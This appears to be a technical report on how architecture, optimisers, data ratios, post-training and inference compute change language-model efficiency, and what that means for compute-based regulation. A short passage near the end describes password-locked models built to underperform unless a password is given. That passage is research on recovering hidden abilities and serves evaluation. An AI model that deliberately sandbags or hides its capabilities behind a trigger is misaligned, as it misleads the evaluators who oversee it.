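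Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher, although it was trained with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense model with 3.7 × 10^22. Because the researchers chose the model sizes and fixed the amount of text, the result doesn't show how the best model of each kind would compare at equal compute.

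Gundlach and colleagues had reviewed earlier comparisons and estimated the gain at no more than about 2x. The two estimates may be compatible. If the gain grows with compute and with the number of unused experts, older, smaller models with fewer experts should gain less.

The difference affects how to interpret the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, with DeepSeek-V3, which activates 9 of the 257 experts in each of its expert layers (about 3.5%). The updated DeepSeek-V3 was roughly 100 times as efficient as Llama. Other causes must account for a factor of about 14 if DeepSeek-V3's architecture made it 7 times as efficient, or 50 if the architecture only doubled its efficiency.

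### The Muon optimiser

AdamW, the standard optimiser for years, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as one matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Published estimates of its advantage over AdamW differ.

| Comparison | Muon's gain over AdamW | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| *Muon* (2025) | about 2x | rises slightly |
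| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) | 1.55x (1.49–1.63x) | stays about the same |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 1.1–1.4x | falls |

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW most thoroughly of the three. They compared it with ten other optimisers, adjusting the settings of each separately until further changes stopped helping. The advantage of Muon and similar optimisers over AdamW fell from 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. They argue that many claims of a twofold gain come from weak baselines. Several earlier studies had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing just the learning rate in those settings made a model with 0.1 billion parameters train up to twice as fast.

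By contrast, *Muon* scaled Muon's updates to match AdamW's so that the same settings would work for both. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimisers can need very different settings, so sharing them doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Their own result is also limited, because they tested nothing above 1.2 billion parameters and their 1.1x figure comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size.

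The answer also depends on how the researcher measures compute. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW beat Muon on language models when compared by training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimiser step. Wen and colleagues cite work suggesting that a good implementation can reduce the overhead to under 10%. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the optimiser step.

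Tuning may matter more than Muon itself for the spread between models. The penalty for a badly chosen learning rate was as large as the largest gain claimed for Muon. Anyone can copy Muon from published code, but finding good settings for a new model takes experiments, and developers don't always publish the results.

### Diffusion against autoregressive models

Nearly all released language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills in several at once, which can make it much faster to use. A 2025 study by Nie and colleagues reported that diffusion models needed 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

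Wang, He and colleagues (2026) re-examined that figure with about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They compared ten variants: one autoregressive model, one diffusion model that processes the whole text at once, and two diffusion designs that process it in blocks, each with four block sizes. They trained every variant at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with seven to ten model sizes at each budget.

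| Diffusion model | Compute needed relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring method | 17.8x |
| The same trained models, exact scoring | 12.8x |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6x |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8x |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6x |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0x |

The drop from 17.8x to 12.8x comes entirely from a change in the scoring method. The old method gives only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss, and it assumes that the model fills in tokens in random order. In practice, these models first fill in the tokens they predict with the most confidence, and Wang and colleagues computed the exact loss for that order.

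The rest of the reduction comes from changes to the model. Using an encoder for the finished text and a decoder for the current block reduces the compute needed for each training step. Smaller blocks add to the reduction, but they also make the model less of a diffusion model. With blocks of one token, it would generate text from left to right like any other language model. The 3.0x reduction therefore comes partly from giving up some of the parallel generation that makes diffusion attractive.

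To check whether the gap would persist, Wang and colleagues trained three of the variants with 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three times their largest earlier budget. All three had about 1.1% higher loss than the fitted curves predicted, but the gaps between them were within 2% of the predicted gaps. The main weaknesses are that they used one random seed throughout and a single learning rate, taken from the earlier study, that may suit some variants better than others.

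Diffusion models are still too rare to add much to the spread among released models. But the study shows how unreliable a compute factor for a whole type of architecture can be, since different scoring and a few design choices reduced the factor for diffusion models about sixfold.

### When gains multiply

If better text cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 for any network, and a better optimiser cuts it by a factor of 2 for any text, using both cuts it by a factor of 6. Measured combined gains are usually smaller than this.

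Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes and predicted a 21.7x gain for a modern transformer over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9x. For four changes made since the early transformer, they predicted 3.55x and measured 1.33x. This second gap may be exaggerated because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. In individual training runs, the four changes together gave a 2.7x gain.

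Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part can work worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. If so, removing one modern part at a time overstates each part's importance. Gains can also overlap because two changes solve the same problem. If a better optimiser and better rescaling both make training more stable, a network that already has one will benefit less from the other. Some changes help only in combination with a particular other change. Adam, on which AdamW is based, clearly helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

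Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. An additive fit, which gives each corpus and each recipe a fixed number of points, explained 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. Their compute factors suggest more overlap. Multiplying 12.0x by 3.7x gives 44x, but the 2025 recipe and corpus together improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Both results could be explained if the newest combination's scores rise more steeply with compute, because its lead would then be smaller at the low budgets where it matches the 2019 pair.

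In both experiments, the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude, was about 70% of the sum of the individual gains. By that rough rule, two separate 3x improvements would together be worth about 4.7x rather than 9x. Adding up published gains will therefore tend to overestimate how far ahead a developer could be.

### Data or architecture among released models

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most progress in training efficiency, and a few scale-dependent changes for much of the rest. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also argues for data, but reports signs that new architectures and optimisers have begun to contribute more. Explanations of progress over time do not necessarily explain the spread between models at one time, because an improvement that every developer adopts raises all the scores and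 leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Improvements to architectures and optimizers spread quickly. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), three Chinese companies used the Muon optimizer to train Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Anyone who downloads an open model can work out its architecture from the files. The files don't contain the training text, and large developers rarely publish it. Data is therefore more likely to cause lasting differences between large developers. It is less likely to do so between small developers, who can all download the same public corpora.

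Differences in architecture matter more while developers are still switching to a new design, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3 suggests. They mostly disappear once most developers have switched.

A rough calculation shows how much of the spread data and architecture could each explain. Suppose that differences in data are worth 10x between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same period, and differences in architecture and optimiser are worth 3x. Dividing the logarithms by 2.56, as before, gives standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.19 orders of magnitude. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implied a total standard deviation of 0.78 among major developers' models with the same compute and release period. The variances of independent causes add, so data would explain about 25% of the total variance and architecture about 6%. If the mixture-of-experts gain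 raised the architecture figure to 7x, its share would be about 18%.

The 10x for data may be too high. After equal preparation for MMLU, the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested differed by only about 1.5–4x, although they came from many developers with different training texts. Even if 10x is right, data and architecture together explain less than half of the variance. The rest comes from post-training, the amount of training text, errors in the compute figures and chance.

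## Training past the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer can spend the same compute on a large model trained on less text or a small model trained on more. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training 80 billion on 1.5 trillion, but the larger model should be noticeably more capable. A compute figure alone doesn't show which of the two a developer has trained.

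### The loss formula and the best split

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between parameters and text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

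With a fixed budget C, D equals C/(6N), so a larger model has to read less text. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

In practice α and β are nearly equal, so the optimal N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and their ratio stays nearly constant at about 20 tokens per parameter.

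DeepMind's largest Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher.

The constants they published were wrong, however. They imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both Chinchilla itself and the two other methods in the same study. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. Their corrected version is

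L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which puts the best ratio back at about 20.

### Why developers overtrain on purpose

Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the compute used in training, but a model also uses compute each time someone runs it. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model takes less compute to run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues count the compute for both training and use. In one example, a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss would take about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more, but running it would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP less. The developer would save 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total.

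Overtraining can also help when users let a model try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had the same training compute and the same compute for answering. On a word-prediction test, a model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts with the compute that a model with 455 million needed for two. The smaller model got at least one attempt right on 49.9% of questions, and the larger on 27.3%. The comparison favours the smaller model because it assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts.

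### Eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratio as roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training compute was 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula shows how much compute the same loss would have taken at the best split:

1. The parameter term is 482.01/(8 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.173, and the data term is 2085.43/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658 = 0.032. Together they add 0.205 to the minimum loss, so L is about 2.022.
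2. At the best split, the data term must be 0.3478/0.3658 = 0.95 times the parameter term. Dividing 0.205 in that proportion gives 0.105 for parameters and 0.100 for data.
3. Solving 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.105 gives N ≈ 34 billion parameters. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.100 gives D ≈ 645 billion tokens.
4. Training that model would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 8-billion-parameter model therefore used 5.5 times as much training compute as it needed to reach its loss, a difference of 0.74 orders of magnitude. But running it takes only about a quarter as much compute as running the 34-billion-parameter model. Once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens for users, the compute saved by running the smaller model equals the extra compute used to train it.

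Smaller departures from the best ratio cost very little. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, assuming that α and β are equal. From their version, a model trained at r times the best ratio needs

((r^η + r^(−η))/2)^(1/η)

times as much compute as a model with the same loss at the best split, where η is half of α, or about 0.178 with the corrected constants.

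| Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the best ratio | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1x |
| 40 | 2 | 1.04x |
| 80 | 4 | 1.2x |
| 200 | 10 | 1.6x |
| 600 | 30 | 2.6x |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.5x |

The exact optimum is hard to locate, but this flatness makes it less important. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with both exponents at about 0.35, the best ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A. Raising B by a quarter would nearly double the best ratio, but a developer who still trained at 20 would waste only about 4% of the compute.

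At extreme ratios, more text can't make up for having too few parameters. The best split of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP would be about 81 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.968. The 8-billion-parameter model's loss would stay above 1.990 even with unlimited text, because the parameter term alone adds 0.173.

### How well the formula holds for overtrained models

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with fairly ordinary ratios, so the 5.5x figure is an extrapolation. The first large test, by Gadre and colleagues, covered 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using runs that took 300 times less compute. Loss also fell with compute at about the same rate at each ratio, which suggests that the penalty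 for a given ratio doesn't change much with scale.

In the example above, a 0.7% error in loss corresponds to about a 1.5-fold change in compute, because most of the loss of 2.022 is unavoidable. A 2% error corresponds to about a threefold change.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as they added text, even at the highest ratios. However, formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much extra text helped at extreme ones. If the corrected constants also overestimate this benefit, the real penalty for an 8-billion-parameter model is more than 5.5x. None of the curves Sardana and colleagues fitted matched the smallest model's longest runs well.

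Newer work suggests that the formula itself is too simple. It adds the parameter and data terms together, so it assumes that the benefit of extra text doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of several hundred runs in total and found that the two do interact. They use

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the original formula when k is 1. On their main data k was between 0.31 and 0.45. When they predicted the largest runs at ratios of 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the new formula was off by 0.4% on average and the old one by 1.9%. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own measurements, though, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well.

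In the worked example, Videau and colleagues' published constants give a penalty of about 3x for one set of runs and 5.6x for the other. The uncorrected constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 2.5x. A reasonable range for the penalty at 1,900 tokens per parameter is therefore about 2.5–5.6x, or 0.4–0.75 orders of magnitude. The corrected formula's 5.5x is near the top of that range.

### Whether equal loss means equal scores

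These penalties all compare models with equal loss, but developers and regulators care about what models can do. Gadre and colleagues found that average error on 17 benchmarks closely followed loss among models trained on the same text. They predicted the average error of their overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. Sardana and colleagues also found that loss was closely related to average performance on many benchmarks, across a wide range of data-to-parameter ratios. So an overtrained small model and a larger model with the same loss should have similar general ability, at least before post-training.

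The relation between loss and error is much weaker for single benchmarks. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Gadre and colleagues' predictions of the error on HellaSwag were off by 26–82%, depending on the training text. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ considerably in a particular skill. The relation also may not hold between models trained on different text.

### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

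Some of what a model gains from long pre-training may disappear in post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. Before tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on several question-answering benchmarks. Its overall performance was then about the same as that of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

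These versions came from a single training run, so they also differed in their learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, giving each model its own complete learning-rate schedule. The longer they had pre-trained a model, the more its predictions of ordinary text deteriorated when they fine-tuned it with fixed settings or added random noise to its parameters. Choosing the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task prevented this deterioration in some cases but not all.

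*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the problem to the falling learning rate during pre-training. As the rate falls, the model settles on parameter values where small changes affect the loss more, so fine-tuning does more damage. In tests on four 1-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning in smaller steps preserved more of the original ability for the same progress on the new task.

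It isn't clear how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. Roberts and colleagues found that their overtrained models still beat compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning when both had the same budget for repeated attempts, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning.

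The harm adds little to the compute penalty. By the corrected formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens has used about 7 times the compute needed to reach its loss. If fine-tuning reduces it to the level of the version trained on half the tokens, the penalty rises only to about 9 times, because the second half of training improved the model only slightly.

### How much overtraining adds to the spread

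Among models trained with equal compute, overtraining can account for a gap of about half to three quarters of an order of magnitude, and nearly one in extreme cases. It contributes less to the typical difference between models. If overtraining penalties were spread evenly on a log scale between 1x and 5.5x, their standard deviation would be 0.74/√12 = 0.21 orders of magnitude. They would then account for about 7–8% of the variance among major developers' models with the same compute and release period.

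The contribution is probably even smaller near the European threshold, because extreme ratios require more text than developers normally use. A developer with 10^25 FLOP and 18 trillion tokens, about what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, could train a 93-billion-parameter model. At roughly 190 tokens per parameter, the penalty would be about 1.7x.

Overtraining can also hide differences between recipes. In the earlier comparison, Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1 405B with a fifth of the compute, even though Qwen was trained on about 250 tokens per parameter and Llama on about 39. By the formula, Qwen's penalty is 1.8x and Llama's is 1.07x. If both developers had used the best split, the fivefold gap would have been about eightfold, assuming the same constants apply to both models.

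Training past the compute-optimal ratio also distorts comparisons within a family. Meta trained Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the smallest is by far the most overtrained. The largest used about 53 times as much compute as the smallest, but compute-optimal models with the same losses would differ by a factor of about 270. Scores therefore rise more steeply with compute in this family than they would if every model were compute-optimal. Ho and colleagues used Llama families to convert differences in capability into differences in compute, so the compute factors in the direct comparisons may be too low.

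A small, heavily overtrained model is less capable than its training compute suggests, because most of that compute went into text from which the model could learn little more. A regulator who saw 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and expected a typical compute-optimal model would overestimate Llama 3 8B, which is the safer mistake. A regulator whose expectations came from overtrained models could instead underestimate a compute-optimal model, which could be as capable as an overtrained one trained with several times the compute.

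## Post-training and inference compute on the same base model

Two models built on the same base model share their pre-training compute, data and architecture, so any gap between their scores, apart from measurement error, must come from post-training or from how they are run. To make InstructGPT, an early example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples of people following instructions and then rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer. This took about 0.3% of the original training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that without this extra training, GPT-3 would have needed more than 3,900 times its training compute to follow instructions as well. They found that the extra training produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

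### How post-training raises scores

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests and good answers until it reliably answers. This training adds little knowledge. Consistent with that, Zhang and colleagues found that base models score near the capability boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5.

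In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. GRPO, a common version, rewards each attempt only relative to the others on the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem where every attempt fails.

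The result is usually a model that reasons at length before answering. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its network, and it can build on the steps it has already written. It can also detect a mistake and try again. Tool use also helps. The model writes a command for a calculator or a search engine, and a program runs it and adds the result to the model's text. A small model that is bad at arithmetic can then get sums right.

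### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods improve different benchmarks by different amounts. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute-equivalent factor used earlier, applied to one model before and after a known change. If a model trained with compute C would have needed training compute C' to match its enhanced score without the enhancement, the gain is C'/C. The definition assumes compute-optimal training in both cases.

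| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1x |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26x on one set of language tasks, less on others | none | 5–50x |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
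| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x on one mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| An agent that plans and retries | over 10x on one coding benchmark | none | about 80x |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5x in science, over 67x in mathematics | 10% | 1x |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that most of the methods they reviewed improve a model as much as training it with over 5 times the compute would, and many as much as over 20 times. They ran no experiments of their own and express little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are lower bounds because they come from finding a larger model that the enhanced one could beat. Toolformer, for instance, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train.

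That bound is too high, because GPT-3 was far from compute-optimal. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the formula in the previous section, a compute-optimal model could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of the compute, which reduces the bound to about 12x. The two models were also trained on different text.

The gains are also mostly narrow. More pre-training improves a model at almost everything, whereas access to a calculator improves it only at arithmetic. So a 20x gain on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent overall to one trained with 20 times the compute.

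### Reasoning training

Reasoning training has broader effects than most of these methods. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training by comparing o1 with GPT-4o. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x.

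Ho and colleagues' scale, which covers more benchmarks, gives a rough check on Epoch AI's range. At the slope they found within the Llama families, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is equivalent to about a 20x increase in compute, well inside that range.

Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of the new training from that of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly 3x if the total is 10x. The separation is imperfect because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

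Epoch AI's method could also underestimate the gain. Later GPT models benefited from better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but Epoch AI's fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates how much extra compute helps, so the method converts o1's lead into too small a multiple of compute.

On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. They gained a great deal at mathematics but little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, so the average gain on benchmarks is probably larger than the gain on ordinary work.

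Even so, a 10x gain that only some models have widens the spread considerably. If half of a sample had reasoning training and half didn't, the gain would add a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Combining this with the 0.78 estimated earlier for non-reasoning models trained with similar compute in the same period gives a standard deviation of about 0.93, which raises the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles from about 100x to about 240x.

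### How much compute reinforcement learning adds

Few developers disclose how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3. This matches the share of about 20% given earlier. The estimate assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens takes 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Learning from them takes three times as much, for a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

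That share is small, but it can grow quickly. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, four months later. If DeepSeek increased R1's reinforcement learning compute tenfold on the same base model, that training would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the pre-training compute. Counting only pre-training would then understate the total almost threefold.

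Two models with equal pre-training compute could thus differ threefold in total compute, and two with equal total compute could have used very different shares of it for pre-training. Comparing recipes at equal compute now requires both the pre-training and total figures, and for most closed models neither is public.

### One model at six output limits

A benchmark score also depends on how much text the evaluator lets the model write. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Budget Internalization* with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, cutting off every attempt at about 4,000 tokens in one version and about 8,000 in another. Attempts that hadn't finished by then earned no reward.

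They then tested all three versions on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with three answers per problem. The scores for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Limit on output (tokens) | Before further training | Trained with 4k limit | Trained with 8k limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0% | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| 4k | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8k | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
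| 16k | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32k | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64k | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The original model's score rose from 1% to 78% as the limit increased from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, with no change to its parameters. Its average answer became about seven times as long. Further training greatly improved scores at short limits but lowered them at long ones, so the ranking of the three versions reverses somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. An evaluator who tested only at 8,000 tokens would have ranked the original model far below both versions with further training.

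The original model scored badly at short token limits partly because the limits cut off its answers, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. At 4,000 tokens, this happened to every AIME answer. To measure the effect, Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at the limit and prompted it for an immediate answer. On GPQA Diamond, this alone raised its score from 4% to 60%, close to the 67% of the version trained with the 4,000-token limit. On AIME, it raised the score only from about 1% to 9%, so most of the trained version's gain to 36% came from learning to solve problems in fewer steps.

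The trained versions stopped improving because they no longer wrote long answers. With 64,000 tokens available, they used only about 5,000 and 6,000 on average, compared with 27,000 for the original model. Making the 4,000-token version continue its reasoning didn't raise its AIME score. Training probably caused this by rewarding only short solutions, even on problems that need long ones. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it could still use longer limits.

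This further training ran for 300 steps of 256 attempts, each at most about 8,000 tokens long, which comes to roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That would be less than 0.1% of the pre-training compute even if Alibaba had pre-trained on only a trillion tokens. The three versions therefore have almost the same total training compute, yet their scores at 64,000 tokens differ by up to 30 points.

Two other small models, from Google and Nvidia, showed the same reversal on AIME. The harm at long limits was much smaller on GPQA Diamond and a coding benchmark, where the Qwen version trained with the 8,000-token limit ended only one or two points below the original. The researchers tested no models with more than about 5 billion active parameters. A developer who trains with much longer limits may avoid the problem altogether.

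### Capabilities that fine-tuning uncovers

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new or draw out an ability it gained in pre-training. The model's score before fine-tuning doesn't show which will happen, because a model can give the same failing answers whether the ability is hidden or missing.

One way to tell whether post-training adds an ability or draws out an existing one is to measure how many parameters have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned only a small random subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters can't store much knowledge of a subject, so the ability must largely have been in the base model already.

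Another approach measures how much usable information a model absorbs from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) estimates this by adding up the bits needed to encode the examples when the model predicts each one before learning from it, then subtracting the bits the finished model would need for the same examples. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from a single example can bring a model to a large part of its maximum performance when it already has the ability.

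This makes it risky to rely on a low test score, because even people with small budgets can unlock abilities that the test missed. But evaluators can use the same methods to look for those abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

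Suitable examples for fine-tuning can be hard to find. Greenblatt and Roger also warn that fine-tuning may not reveal abilities that exceed those of the people who write the examples. These are among the abilities that worry evaluators most.

Fine-tuning can also give early warning of what larger models will do unaided. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which models score no better than chance until their pre-training loss falls below some level E, after which scores rise. They modelled this as

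score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing and A is the slope after the rise begins. Fine-tuning on examples of the task made the rise begin in weaker models, and more examples moved it further. The researchers fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Extrapolating D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

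On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. In the best cases, Snell and colleagues could predict an ability using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it appeared, which gives useful but limited warning. They tested mainly on tasks where larger models had already succeeded, and before reasoning training gave developers another way to raise scores.

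### Inference compute in place of training compute

If a model can do better by writing more, then training compute puts no fixed ceiling on what it can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this breaks the link on which training-compute thresholds depend. From earlier studies he takes a rough exchange rate, in which ten times the inference compute improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. His rule of thumb is

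effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, a gain of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. The range that Ord cites gives results from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

The Claude comparison suggests a lower rate than Ord's rule. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, for which the rule predicts a gain of 5x to 8x. Epoch AI's estimates imply a gain of about 3x, but they are too uncertain to rule out Ord's figure.

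A single exchange rate also can't hold for every model. The Qwen version trained with the 8,000-token limit scored the same at 16,000 tokens as at 64,000, so the extra tokens didn't help. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. He argues that developers are quickly pushing these plateaus back. For example, OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

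The main reply to Ord's argument is that using a hundred times as much inference compute per task costs roughly a hundred times as much, and the same chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks. A company that wanted to automate a million jobs this way would need vast data centres. Ord makes this point himself and expects the high cost to soften the first impact of very capable systems.

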